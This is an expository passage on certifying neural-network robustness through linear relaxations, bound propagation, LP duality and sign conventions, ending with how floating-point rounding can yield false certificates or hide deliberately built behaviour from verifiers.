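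A rough calculation explains the size of these intervals. The width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the weights into a neuron with 100 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, their absolute values add up to about 8. The ReLUs remove about half of the incoming width, so each layer multiplies the width by about 4. The first layer's intervals are about 0.11 wide, and four more layers widen them to about 29, close to the widths of 25 and 28 that Wong and Kolter report. In the real network, the small changes in 100 neurons largely cancel one another.

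They caution against drawing strong conclusions from an experiment on random networks. They also find that their relaxation becomes substantially weaker as ε rises to 0.1 and then 0.25, because more ReLUs become unstable.

### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the network's input rather than by an interval, so it keeps track of how neurons depend on a common input. For every unstable ReLU, it keeps the upper edge of the triangle and replaces the two lower edges with the single lower bound z ≥ ah, where the slope a may be any number from 0 to 1.

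To bound a pre-activation from below, the method starts from its weighted sum over the previous layer's outputs. It replaces each positively weighted output with its lower line and each negatively weighted output with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the previous layer's pre-activations, which are themselves weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the substitution eventually gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the box is easy to compute, as in the first layer. As Salman and colleagues point out, stopping after one layer and inserting known intervals there gives interval arithmetic, so the two methods are the ends of a range defined by how many layers the substitution goes back.

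The choice of slope can matter a great deal. For class C in the example network, the method must bound z1 − z2 from above, using the upper line for z1 and the lower line for z2:

z1 − z2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε − a(x1 − x2)

The right-hand side is at most 2ε when a = 0 or a = 1/2, and this bound is exact. When a = 1, it can reach 3ε, which is looser than the bound from interval arithmetic. These choices of a give the following margin bounds.

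| Method | A − B | A − C |
|---|---|---|
| True worst-case margin | b − 2ε | b − 2ε |
| Linear program | b − 3ε | b − 2ε |
| Linear propagation, a = 0 or 1/2 | b − 3ε | b − 2ε |
| Linear propagation, a = 1 | b − 3ε | b − 3ε |
| Interval arithmetic | b − 4ε | b − 2ε |

The linear program includes both lower edges, so it doesn't require a choice of slope. Linear propagation therefore cannot give a tighter bound when both methods use the same l and u. Every method in the table gives a valid bound, so one can run several and keep the tightest result for each neuron.

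Wong and Kolter set the slope of the lower line to a = u/(u − l), which makes it parallel to the upper line. CROWN, another propagation method, chooses a separately for each ReLU from its bounds to reduce the error. α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the best bound. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes α-CROWN in detail. These methods also correspond to feasible solutions of the dual problem, which is why they need no LP solver.

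Linear propagation takes more computation than interval arithmetic because the bounds for each layer require a pass back through all the earlier ones, so the time grows with the square of the depth. In Wong and Kolter's version, most of the computation goes to passes through the network, one for every input coordinate and one for every unstable ReLU. They considered this completely infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Implementations have improved considerably since then, and Chiu and colleagues report that propagation methods based on linear relaxations now scale to networks with millions of neurons.

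### Two linear programs per neuron

The most accurate way to obtain l and u within this framework is to solve linear programs for them too. For a neuron in layer k, l is the minimum of its pre-activation h subject to the constraints of all earlier layers, and u is the maximum. The programs for one layer can be solved in parallel, but the layers must be handled in order, because each layer's bounds define the triangles used in the programs for later layers. These bounds are valid for the same reason as the LP bound.

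Planet combines this approach with interval arithmetic, which takes less computation. In a worked example in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet first computes interval bounds and then builds the linear program from them.

Salman and colleagues applied the full procedure on a large scale. They estimate that checking ten test images on a network with 10,000 neurons takes about 100,000 linear programs. At around 10 seconds each, these would take about a million seconds, or 11 days, on one processor. The estimate counts one program per neuron for each image, so counting the lower and upper bounds separately would double it. The final programs, one for each rival class, add only 90 when there are ten classes.

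The whole study ran about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 CPU-years, or roughly seven seconds per job. That total covers many networks, training methods and values of ε, so certifying one classifier takes less computation. The programs took longer to solve for wider and deeper networks, and for neurons in later layers, whose programs contain more variables and constraints.

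Some of this computation is avoidable. If quickly computed bounds already show that a ReLU is always on or always off, its equation is exact and tighter bounds would not improve it. Only the remaining, unstable ReLUs need programs. If the quick bounds showed that all but 121 of a network's 4,804 ReLUs were stable, the number of programs would fall from 9,608 to 242. Salman and colleagues did not use stability to skip programs, and they suggest this as a possible reason why their programs ran more slowly on robustly trained networks than on ordinary ones.

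They also tested a compromise that computes all the pre-activation bounds with Wong and Kolter's fast method and solves only the final programs exactly. For ten classes, this takes nine linear programs per image. It needs much less computation than the full procedure, but the final programs still use the fast method's loose values of l and u, as in the example with class D. In their experiments, even the full procedure narrowed the gap to the true answer only modestly, so the much greater computation is often hard to justify for a whole test set. The full procedure makes more sense for a few inputs that faster bounds almost certify.

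### Perturbation sets other than boxes

Anderson and colleagues allow the input set to be any bounded set described by linear inequalities, not just a box. Switching from the box to another such set only requires replacing the first line of constraints and recomputing the pre-activation bounds. To limit the total change over all pixels to δ, for example, one adds a variable tⱼ for each pixel with tⱼ ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and tⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ, and requires the sum of all the tⱼ to be at most δ. To model a uniform change in brightness, one adds a single variable s between −ε and ε and sets x′ⱼ = xⱼ + s for every pixel. Because all pixels then change by the same amount, the set is far smaller than the box and the certificate is easier to obtain.

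A ball, which limits the straight-line distance between x and x′, has a curved surface that no finite number of linear inequalities can describe exactly. A box can enclose the ball, but Chiu and colleagues note that the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of coordinates. For an image with 784 pixels, that factor is 28.

It is better to compute the bounds from the ball itself than from the enclosing box. In the first layer, this only changes the formula for l and u, replacing the sum of the absolute weights with the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example network, a disc of radius ε gives bounds of −√2ε and √2ε instead of −2ε and 2ε. The upper inequalities then limit z1 + z2 to x1 + √2ε, which is at most about 2.41ε on the disc. The bound for B is therefore about b − 2.41ε, compared with b − 3ε for the box and a true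 worst case of b − 2ε. For C, the disc gives b − √2ε, which is again exact, while the box gives b − 2ε.

The same difficulty arises in later layers, because propagation methods such as α-CROWN still enclose each layer's possible pre-activations in a box when they relax its ReLUs. Chiu and colleagues propose a method that also tracks how the weights stretch and rotate the ball. This gives an exact representation of the first layer's pre-activations, using nonlinear constraints as well as linear ones.

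## Bounding the program without solving it

Most practical verifiers never call an LP solver. A certificate needs only a positive lower bound on the linear program's minimum, and a backward pass through the network can compute one. Wong and Kolter used this method because they considered it impractical to solve a program with a variable for every activation, once for each image and each rival class. Leading verifiers still use linear bound propagation instead of a solver, according to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026).

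The computation is simple enough to run under cryptographic protection. In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, Song, Luan and colleagues (2026) let a network's owner and an input's owner compute a margin bound together while keeping the weights and the input private. Their runs took between 0.1 and 200 seconds.

### Weighted sums of constraints

The theory behind these methods is linear-programming duality. In the example network at (0, 0), the program for class B minimises b − z1 − z2, and its constraints include these five:

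- z1 ≤ h1/2 + ε
- z2 ≤ h2/2 + ε
- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 − x2
- x1 ≤ ε

Adding the two inequalities for z1 and z2 gives z1 + z2 ≤ (h1 + h2)/2 + 2ε. The two equations make (h1 + h2)/2 equal to x1, which is at most ε, so z1 + z2 is at most 3ε. The margin is therefore at least b − 3ε at every feasible point, which is the LP bound, obtained here without any search.

The general method multiplies each constraint by a weight and adds the results. Inequalities need weights of zero or more, while equations can have weights of either sign. If each variable has the same coefficient in the sum as in the objective, the constant left over is a lower bound on the objective. Such weights are a feasible solution of the dual problem, which is to find the weights that give the highest bound. In the example, the weights are 1 for each triangle inequality, ½ for each equation, 1 for x1 ≤ ε and 0 for every other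 constraint.

No feasible dual solution can give a bound above the minimum of the linear program. This is weak duality, and it holds because the bound applies at every feasible point, including the one with the smallest margin. Badly chosen weights therefore make the bound looser but never false. For example, bounding each output separately, with z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + ε ≤ 2ε and the same limit for z2, wastefully puts weight on both x2 ≤ ε and x2 ≥ −ε. This gives the valid bound b − 4ε, the same as interval arithmetic.

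A dual search can therefore stop at any time and still give a valid bound. A search over feasible points of the original program approaches the minimum from above, so stopping it early can give a value that is too high. With b = 1 and ε = 0.6, such a search might start at x1 = x2 = 0, where the margin over B is 1. Taking 1 as the bound would certify a network that misclassifies the input (0.6, 0.6).

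Using the dual need not loosen the bound. For any linear program with a finite minimum, the best dual bound equals that minimum, a result known as strong duality.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter find dual weights with a procedure that closely resembles backpropagation, working back from the margin to the input one layer at a time. The procedure assigns a number ν̂ to each ReLU's output z and a number ν to its input h. At each layer, the margin is at least some constant minus the sum of ν̂z over that layer's outputs. In the last hidden layer the margin is m·z + m₀, so ν̂ = −m and the constant is m₀. A positive ν̂ means that a larger output would lower the margin.

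Going back through a ReLU means replacing its output with a linear function of its input. The choice of function depends on the ReLU's pre-activation bounds l and u and on the sign of ν̂:

| ReLU | Sign of ν̂ | Relation used | ν | Constant added to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | Either | z = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | Either | z = h | ν̂ | 0 |
| Unstable | Positive | z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l) | ν̂u/(u − l) | lν |
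| Unstable | Negative | z ≥ αh | αν̂ | 0 |

If ν̂ is positive at an unstable ReLU, the margin is smallest when the output is as large as possible, so the procedure uses the upper edge of the triangle. That edge passes above the ReLU's graph, which adds the constant lν and lowers the bound, since l is negative.

If ν̂ is negative, the margin is smallest when the output z is as small as possible. The triangle has two lower edges, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ h. Weighting z ≥ h by α and z ≥ 0 by 1 − α gives z ≥ αh for any α from 0 to 1, and each unstable ReLU can have its own α. This is the lower line of linear bound propagation, whose slope most papers write as α.

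Next, the procedure goes back through the layer's weighted sums. Substituting h = Wz + c turns −ν·h into −ν·c − (Wᵀν)·z. The new ν̂ for each output in the previous layer is the sum of the ν values of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The layer's constants contribute −ν·c to the bound.

After the last of these steps, every input coordinate j has a number ν̂ⱼ⁽⁰⁾. The lower bound on the margin is then

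J = m₀ − Σ ν⁽ᵏ⁾·c⁽ᵏ⁾ − ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x − ε Σ |ν̂ⱼ⁽⁰⁾| + Σ l·max(ν, 0)

The first sum runs over the hidden layers, the second over the input coordinates and the third over the unstable ReLUs.

The term m₀ collects the constants of the final layer, the terms −ν⁽ᵏ⁾·c⁽ᵏ⁾ collect those of the hidden layers, and −ν̂⁽⁰⁾·x comes from the original input. The term with ε is the most the perturbation can subtract, reached when every coordinate moves in the direction that lowers the margin. The last term sums the constants lν from the upper edges. If no ReLU is unstable, this term is zero and J is exact.

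With a ball of radius ε instead of a box, Σ |ν̂ⱼ⁽⁰⁾| becomes the square root of the sum of the squares.

Wong and Kolter call this procedure the dual network. It differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the unstable ReLUs, where it multiplies positive numbers by u/(u − l) and negative ones by α. Once l and u are known, each rival class requires one backward pass.

They also prove that maximising J over all the slopes is equivalent to solving the dual problem, so the best slopes give the LP bound. Their proof assumes that an optimal solution never puts weight on both the upper edge and a lower edge of the same triangle. Those edges together imply l ≤ h ≤ u, so weighting both could improve the bound only if l or u were tighter than the constraints on the earlier layers already imply, which is never the case when l and u are computed from the same relaxation.

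### The example network again

For class B, the margin is b − z1 − z2, so both outputs start with ν̂ = 1. Both ReLUs have l = −2ε and u = 2ε, which makes u/(u − l) equal to ½, and both inputs therefore get ν = ½. Going back through h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2 gives x1 the number ½ + ½ = 1 and x2 the number ½ − ½ = 0. The perturbation term is −ε, and each ReLU adds −2ε × ½ = −ε, so

J = b − ε − 2ε = b − 3ε

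This equals the LP bound. No slope α appears, because both values of ν̂ are positive.

For class C, the margin is b − z1 + z2, so ν̂ is 1 for the first unit and −1 for the second. The first unit again has ν = ½ and adds −ε. The second has ν = −α and adds nothing. The input numbers are ½ − α for x1 and ½ + α for x2, which gives

J = b − ε − ε(|½ − α| + ½ + α)

For α up to ½, the bracket equals 1 and J = b − 2ε, which is exact. For larger α, the bracket equals 2α and J = b − (1 + 2α)ε. At α = 1, the bound is b − 3ε, which is ε lower than necessary.

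The loss appears in the perturbation term. As the slope α rises to ½, the number at x1 falls by as much as the number at x2 rises, so the sum of their absolute values stays constant. Beyond ½, the number at x1 is negative, and both absolute values grow as α rises.

### How different methods choose the slope

Wong and Kolter fix the slope at u/(u − l), which keeps the two lines parallel. Three other methods from 2018, Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify, use the same slope. Salman and colleagues show that Fast-Lin is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's procedure, although Fast-Lin starts from linear bounds on the network and Wong and Kolter start from the dual problem. Papers use the names inconsistently. Song and colleagues attribute parallel lines to CROWN, while Salman and colleagues attribute them to Fast-Lin and describe CROWN as the method that allows the two slopes to differ.

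With parallel lines, an unstable ReLU multiplies ν̂ by the same factor whether ν̂ is positive or negative, so the backward pass is linear. Reversing the sign of the starting numbers therefore reverses the sign of all later ones, and one pass gives both a lower and an upper bound on a neuron. Wong and Kolter use this to compute l and u, starting the backward pass at each hidden neuron instead of at the margin.

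They also justify their slope theoretically, arguing that any larger α would add another term to the bound. This argument is weak because αh never exceeds max(0, h) for α between 0 and 1, so the lower line adds no constant at its own ReLU. A poor slope loosens the bound further back in the network, as in the calculation for class C.

CROWN and DeepPoly use the slope α that minimises the area between the two lines. Increasing α reduces this area if u is larger than −l and enlarges it if u is smaller, so α is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Salman and colleagues report that CROWN and DeepPoly verify more than the methods with parallel lines. But they minimise the area for each neuron separately, and the smallest area does not always give the best margin bound.

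For instance, shifting the example input slightly to (0.1, 0), with ε = 1, gives both ReLUs l = −1.9 and u = 2.1. The area rule therefore sets α = 1, which is the worst possible slope for class C.

| Slope rule for the second unit | α | Bound on A − C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest area (CROWN, DeepPoly) | 1 | b − 2.95 |
| Flat lower line | 0 | b − 2.1 |
| Parallel lines (Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter) | 0.525 | b − 2.0475 |
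| Best slope, equal to the LP bound | 0.525 | b − 2.0475 |
| True worst-case margin | none | b − 2 |

Parallel lines are optimal here, but elsewhere they can do much worse than the area rule. At the input (−0.1, 0), the area rule sets α = 0 for both units, which proves that z1 + z2 is never negative. Parallel lines give a lower bound of −1.045.

Neither rule is always better, so α-CROWN searches for good slopes. It starts from slopes chosen by a rule and improves them by gradient steps on the bound. It can stop after any number of steps, because every α between 0 and 1 gives a feasible dual solution. Kern and colleagues call it the leading method of its kind, and it is the basis of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025.

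For fixed slopes, the sign of ν̂ already determines which of a ReLU's two lines the minimum uses. Substitution therefore gives the same bound as an LP solver would on the two-line program, under mild conditions that Kern and colleagues mention. The two-line program is usually looser than the triangle program, which has three inequalities per ReLU, but searching over the slopes removes the difference.

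### LP-ALL, LP-LAST and LP-GREEDY

The slopes affect hidden neurons as well as the final margin, because the same backward pass can supply l and u for later layers. Salman and colleagues compare three settings that differ in where they solve linear programs exactly:

| Setting | Pre-activation bounds l and u | Final margin bound |
|---|---|---|
| LP-ALL | Exact linear programs, layer by layer | Exact linear program |
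| LP-LAST | Wong and Kolter's backward pass | Exact linear program |
| LP-GREEDY | Wong and Kolter's backward pass | Wong and Kolter's backward pass |

LP-ALL is the full procedure, with two linear programs per neuron. LP-LAST is a faster compromise, and LP-GREEDY needs no linear programs. All three give valid bounds, but the LP-ALL bound is never below the LP-LAST bound, which is never below the LP-GREEDY bound.

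One more class in the example network can separate them. Let ε = 1, return to the input (0, 0), and give a class E the score

E = 8·ReLU(−z1 − z2 − 0.5)

The outputs z1 and z2 are never negative, so the new ReLU is always off and the worst-case margin A − E is b. LP-ALL's final bound is also b, because its program for the new pre-activation gives u = −0.5, which puts the ReLU in the always-off group.

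Wong and Kolter's backward pass sets α = ½ for the first two ReLUs, so it bounds z1 + z2 from below by x1, which can be −1. This gives the new ReLU an upper bound of u = 0.5. Its lower bound is l = −3.5, so it counts as unstable. Its upper edge is z ≤ (h + 3.5)/8, which limits E to 3 − z1 − z2. LP-LAST then solves the final program exactly, but the program contains this loose triangle. The program's minimum is at z1 = z2 = 0, which gives a bound of b − 3.

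LP-GREEDY uses the same triangle and runs the backward pass once more. The new ReLU starts with ν̂ = 8, and u/(u − l) = ⅛, so ν = 1. The ReLU adds lν = −3.5, and its constant of −0.5 contributes +0.5. Both earlier outputs then have ν̂ = −1, which the slope of ½ turns into ν = −½. The number at x1 is −1 and the number at x2 is 0, so the perturbation subtracts 1. The total is

J = b + 0.5 − 1 − 3.5 = b − 4

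With b = 3.5, LP-ALL and LP-LAST prove that E cannot overtake A, but LP-GREEDY does not. With b = 2, only LP-ALL succeeds.

Tuning the slopes only in the final pass raises LP-GREEDY's bound to b − 3, the same as LP-LAST. Tuning them for the hidden neurons too, with α = 0 for the first two ReLUs, gives u = −0.5 and an exact final bound of b. A method without an LP solver can therefore beat LP-LAST if it also optimises the pre-activation bounds, but it cannot beat LP-ALL, which already has the best l and u this kind of relaxation allows at every layer.

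### A shared ceiling

Salman and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any method that relaxes each layer's activation functions separately, whether it works with the relaxed program or its dual. For ReLU networks, no such method can give a higher bound than LP-ALL, the triangle program with the best layerwise pre-activation bounds.

One might hope to avoid this ceiling by taking the dual of the original problem, with the real ReLUs still in it. Researchers had proposed that approach in 2018. It keeps each z equal to ReLU(h), but it turns the equations between layers into weighted terms in the objective. For class B, a weight of ½ on each of the equations for h1 and h2 turns the objective into

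b + (h1/2 − ReLU(h1)) + (h2/2 − ReLU(h2)) − x1

The three variables can now vary independently. Each bracket equals −|h|/2, which has a minimum of −ε at either end of the interval from −2ε to 2ε. The last term can also fall to −ε, so the bound is b − 3ε. This is the same as the LP bound and still ε below the true worst-case margin.

For any fixed weights, the problem splits into separate minimisations of a linear function over each ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set that contains it, and for a ReLU's graph that convex set is the triangle. Keeping the real ReLU therefore gives the same bound as replacing it with the triangle.

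The theorem assumes that the perturbation set is convex, as boxes and balls are. The functions that bound each activation from above and below must have a finite Lipschitz constant between l and u, which limits how steep they can be. Each layer must also be non-interactive, meaning that no two outputs of an activation function depend on the same pre-activation. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers meet this condition. Max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each window of neurons, also meets it if the windows don't overlap.

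For ReLU networks, ordinary linear-programming theory shows that the relaxed program and its dual have the same optimal value. Salman and colleagues needed a new proof for activations with curved relaxations, because the usual argument requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but its stated bounds are −1 and 1, the only feasible point is a corner of the triangle.

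The ceiling is the best bound that layerwise methods can achieve, not the worst-case margin. Methods that relax several neurons together or split the problem into cases can exceed this ceiling.

### Recent work on tunable relaxations

For a ReLU, every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line that touches the graph. Valid lines are harder to find for the curved activation functions in many newer networks, such as GELU, which is used in the language models GPT and BERT. SLiR, a method by Kern and colleagues, fixes a slope and then shifts the line up or down until the whole curve between l and u lies on the correct side. Every slope therefore gives a valid line, so gradient steps can change the slope while the bound stays sound, as with α for a ReLU.

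SLiR's largest gain was on a digit classifier with the LiSHT activation, x·tanh(x), where it certified 86 of 100 test images and the best competing tool certified 11. No method could have certified more than 95, because an attack had found adversarial examples for the other five. On digit networks with sigmoid and tanh activations, for which α-CROWN already has hand-made relaxations, SLiR certified at best 33 and 21 images, respectively, and α-CROWN certified 33 and 20.

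Much of the gain came from better starting lines rather than from tuning. On the LiSHT network, SLiR certified 81 images before any tuning. Tuning raised the count from 23 to 32 on the digit network with the LogLog activation, but left it at 76 on the one with Swish. On networks for small colour photographs, tuning never added more than two images. It also took far longer, raising the total time on the LogLog digit network from 308 to 4,844 seconds.

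The search also needs limits on the slopes it tries. A line steeper than every part of the curve's convex hull (the smallest convex region containing the curve) is always worse than some line within the hull's range of slopes. When Kern and colleagues allowed a wider range, the LogLog count fell from 32 to 25.

These experiments did not include ReLU networks, where a better search over slopes can bring the bound closer to the LP-ALL ceiling but not past it. Shmuel and Katz (2026, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*) keep tunable slopes for most neurons but add joint constraints on a selected few, which can take the bound past the ceiling. On digit classifiers, their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49% more queries than the original, with a 17% shorter runtime.

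## Reading the sign of the objective

The verdict depends on the signs of the bounds, whether they come from an LP solver or a backward pass. If the bound is positive for every rival class, no input in the perturbation set changes the predicted class. If it is negative for even one rival, the result is inconclusive, because the negative value may come from activations that the relaxation allows but no real input produces.

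### Negative bounds

In the example network with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, the LP bound at (0, 0) is 0.2 for class C and −0.2 for class B. The network is robust, so the bound for B is negative only because of the relaxation. The LP attains this bound at the input (0.4, 0), for example, where the relaxed score of B is 1.2 and the real score is 0.8.

With ε = 0.6, the bound for B is −0.8, and the program reaches it at (0.6, 0). The real network gives B a score of 1.2 there, so this input is an adversarial example. Robust and vulnerable networks can therefore both have negative bounds, and telling them apart takes further work.

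Positive bounds for the other rivals remain valid. With ε = 0.4, C cannot overtake A, so the class can only change to B. That may be enough for a user who worries about only some of the possible mistakes.

### Bounds of exactly zero

A bound of zero means the rival can never score more than the reference class, but the two may tie. With b = 1 and ε = 1/3, the LP bound for B is zero, but there is no tie because the real worst-case margin is 1/3. With ε = 1/2, the bound for C is zero and all three classes tie with a score of 1 at the input (0.5, 0.5).

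Papers differ on whether a bound of exactly zero counts as proof of robustness. Wong and Kolter state their guarantee for bounds of at least zero, but write in a note beside the formula that the bounds must be greater than zero. The mismatch is partly due to notation. Their list of bounds includes the true class, whose margin over itself is always 0, so a strict inequality could never hold for the whole list. For the rival classes, however, the inequality should be strict, because their proof establishes only that the true class scores at least as much as each rival, which does not exclude a tie. Salman and colleagues require strictly positive values, while Tjeng and colleagues count a tie as robust. An exact zero is rare in practice, so treating it as a failure changes few results.

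### Papers that reverse the sign

Like Anderson and colleagues, some other researchers use the opposite sign and maximise the rival's lead, so a negative value certifies. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) define the worst-case margin of a wrong class as the most by which it can exceed the true class. They certify an input if an upper bound on this margin is below zero for every wrong class. A value of −0.2 is a certificate in their convention but inconclusive in Wong and Kolter's. Wong and Kolter also reverse the sign of their own bounds when they put them into a training loss.

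Setting ε to 0 is a way to check which sign convention a program follows. The perturbation set then contains only the original input, no ReLU is unstable, and the bound equals the actual margin. If the network classifies that input correctly and the program returns a positive number, positive values certify robustness.

### True label or predicted class

Salman and colleagues define robustness with the predicted class but use the true label in their experiments. For a correctly classified input, these are the same class. For a misclassified input, the bounds computed with the true label cannot all be positive, because the perturbation set contains the original input, where another class scores higher than the true one.

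The bounds against the predicted class may all be positive even for a misclassified input, because they prove only that the prediction is stable. Wong and Kolter found that misclassified digits tended to have smaller certified radii than correctly classified ones. A large certified radius is therefore weak statistical evidence that the prediction is right.

### Certified accuracy and robust error

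To assess a classifier rather than one prediction, researchers run the procedure on a labeled test set. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust. The remaining share is an upper bound on the robust error, the share of inputs that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some permitted perturbation. An attack gives a lower bound on the robust error, because each success proves that one more input is vulnerable.

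On one digit classifier at ε = 0.1, PGD found errors on 4.11% of the 10,000 test images, and Wong and Kolter's method certified 9,418 images as robust. The robust error therefore lay between 4.11% and 5.82%, with 171 images undecided. The exact method of Tjeng and colleagues later showed that 27 of these were vulnerable and 144 were robust.

The width of this interval measures how much remains unknown, not how robust the network is. For a classifier that recognises human activities from sensor data, Wong and Kolter's interval ran from 21.52% to 21.90%, yet more than a fifth of the inputs were open to error. For an ordinarily trained digit classifier, it ran from 81.68% to 100%. The certificates proved no input safe, so only the attack showed that the network was fragile.

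Papers define "robust error" differently. Wong and Kolter use it for the share of inputs without a certificate, which depends on the method as well as the network. Salman and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that can actually be misclassified under an allowed perturbation, which depends only on the network and the perturbation set. A paper may therefore report a lower robust error in Wong and Kolter's sense because it uses a tighter bound on the same network.

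Certificates from different methods can be pooled, because each input needs only one valid proof. On a digit classifier with 500 hidden units, Tjeng and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 30.81% on the robust error, with many images undecided when time ran out. An earlier verifier had certified 372 of those undecided images. Counting those 372 as certified would lower the upper bound to about 27.1%.

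These percentages are exact for the test images but only estimates for new ones. With 10,000 images, an observed 5.82% has a standard error of about 0.23 percentage points. With 100 images, a common number for slow verifiers, the standard error would be ten times as large.

The choice of ε also limits what any classifier can achieve. If two images from different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them lies in both perturbation sets. The network assigns that image only one class, so at most one of the two originals can be robust for its true label. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this limit applies to every pair of images from different classes once ε reaches 0.5. Wong and Kolter avoided the conflict in a two-dimensional demonstration with ε = 0.08 by placing the data points at least 0.16 apart. Their trained network classified every point robustly.

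### Flagging possible adversarial inputs

A deployed classifier receives inputs without labels, and an attacker may already have altered them. Wong and Kolter test these inputs using the certificate for the predicted class. The system accepts an input if all its bounds are positive and flags it otherwise.

The test works because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker alters each pixel of a correctly classified image x\* by at most ε and produces an image x that the network misclassifies. Then x\* also lies within ε of x. The perturbation set around x therefore contains an image with a different predicted class, so no sound method can certify x. The test therefore flags every adversarial input of this kind, with no false negatives.

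For this argument to hold when the perturbation set is one-sided, the certificate must cover changes in the opposite direction. If the attacker can only lighten pixels, the original is darker than the image the classifier receives, so the certificate must cover darker images.

A false alarm occurs either because an unaltered input lies within ε of an input from another class or because the relaxation is too loose to certify it. In the example network with b = 1 and ε = 0.4, the LP test flags (0, 0) only because the relaxation is loose. It flags (0.2, 0) because x1 can rise to 0.6, where B wins with a score of 1.2.

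Wong and Kolter's error figures give bounds on the test's false-alarm rate. For their robustly trained digit classifier, 5.82% of the unaltered test images had no certificate for the true label. The network misclassified 1.80% of the images, some of which may have had a certificate for the predicted class, so the test would flag between 4.02% and 5.82% of unaltered images. For the digit classifier trained in the ordinary way, the test would flag at least 98.9%, which makes it useless as a filter.

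The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs made by changing a pixel by more than ε or by starting from an image that the network already misclassifies. In either case, a wrong class may pass the test.

### Rounding errors in the verifier

A reported bound of 0.0000001 may be positive only because of numerical error. Most of these calculations use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. LP solvers also accept solutions that violate the constraints slightly, often by up to about one part in a million. Either error can make the reported value slightly positive when the true minimum is slightly negative.

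The example network shows how this can happen and how to prevent it. Let b = 1.99 and ε = 1, so the worst-case margin over C is −0.01. The margin is b − z1 + z2. Since z2 is never negative, we only need to bound z1. The triangle's upper edge gives z1 ≤ h1/2 + ε, where the right side has a maximum of 2. With a weight of exactly 1 on this inequality, the bound is 1.99 − 2 = −0.01.

Suppose the solver instead returns a weight of 0.99, a much larger error than a real solver would make. The weighted inequality then gives 0.99·z1 ≤ 1.98. Subtracting only 1.98 from b gives 0.01, which wrongly certifies a vulnerable network because it ignores the remaining 0.01·z1. Since z1 is at most 2, this term can lower the margin by another 0.02, and including it restores the correct bound of −0.01.

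The same repair works for any approximate dual solution if every variable has known limits. One computes the terms left uncancelled by the weights, uses the limits to find the most these terms could subtract, and lowers the bound by that amount. Directed rounding handles the errors in this calculation by rounding every intermediate result in the unfavourable direction, which is down for a lower bound. The calculations of l and u also need directed rounding, down for l and up for u.

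In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) consider this kind of conservative calculation more practical than exact arithmetic with fractions. Some incomplete verifiers already account for rounding in this way, but many do not. A proof in exact arithmetic would also apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

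They also showed that numerical errors can produce false certificates. They took robustly trained image classifiers and adjusted the brightness of test images until MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, only just certified them as robust. Then they searched each perturbation set for an input that the network misclassified when it was run. They tested 32 digit images and 32 colour photographs on each of five implementations of the networks' convolution layers, and found such an input in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast implementation with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

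A relaxed bound is less vulnerable to these errors because the worst-case margin usually exceeds it by more than the rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. This protection is lost when the relaxation gap is zero, as for class C in the example. Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN produced a false certificate.

Jia and Rinard warn that rounding errors can still invalidate a certificate when the bound must exceed a small threshold, or when one verifies ε = 0.1 but claims only 0.09999. Multiplying the final layer's weights and constants by ten million leaves every prediction unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it magnifies the margins and any rounding errors from earlier layers by the same factor, so no fixed threshold is safe for every network.

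A threshold gives a proof if it comes from a proven limit on the rounding error. Suppose that every score the deployed network computes is within 0.00001 of its exact value, for every input in the perturbation set. Rounding can then shrink the gap between two scores by at most 0.00002, so any sound bound above 0.00002 also certifies the deployed network. Such a limit is difficult to prove for the software and hardware actually in use.

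### Rounding errors in the deployed network

Even an exact bound usually applies to an idealised network that computes with real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that the deployed network is a different mathematical object. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 when calculated from left to right, because the intermediate sum has too many digits to store, but it equals 1 if the large numbers are subtracted first. Double precision gives 1 in either order. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in different orders, so a network's scores can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

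The paper's experiments used digit classifiers with hidden behaviour that such numerical differences could trigger. Some had an accuracy of 98.11% in one setting and 0.11% in another. Raising the batch size from 1 to 10 images on the same graphics processor switched one of them between these accuracies. All eight verifiers tested, including ones that handle their own rounding errors correctly, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the classifiers.

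Someone built these networks to deceive, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce networks this sensitive. The danger is greatest for a buyer who relies on a certificate when accepting a network from an untrusted supplier. For an ordinary network, the main concern is a bound close to zero.

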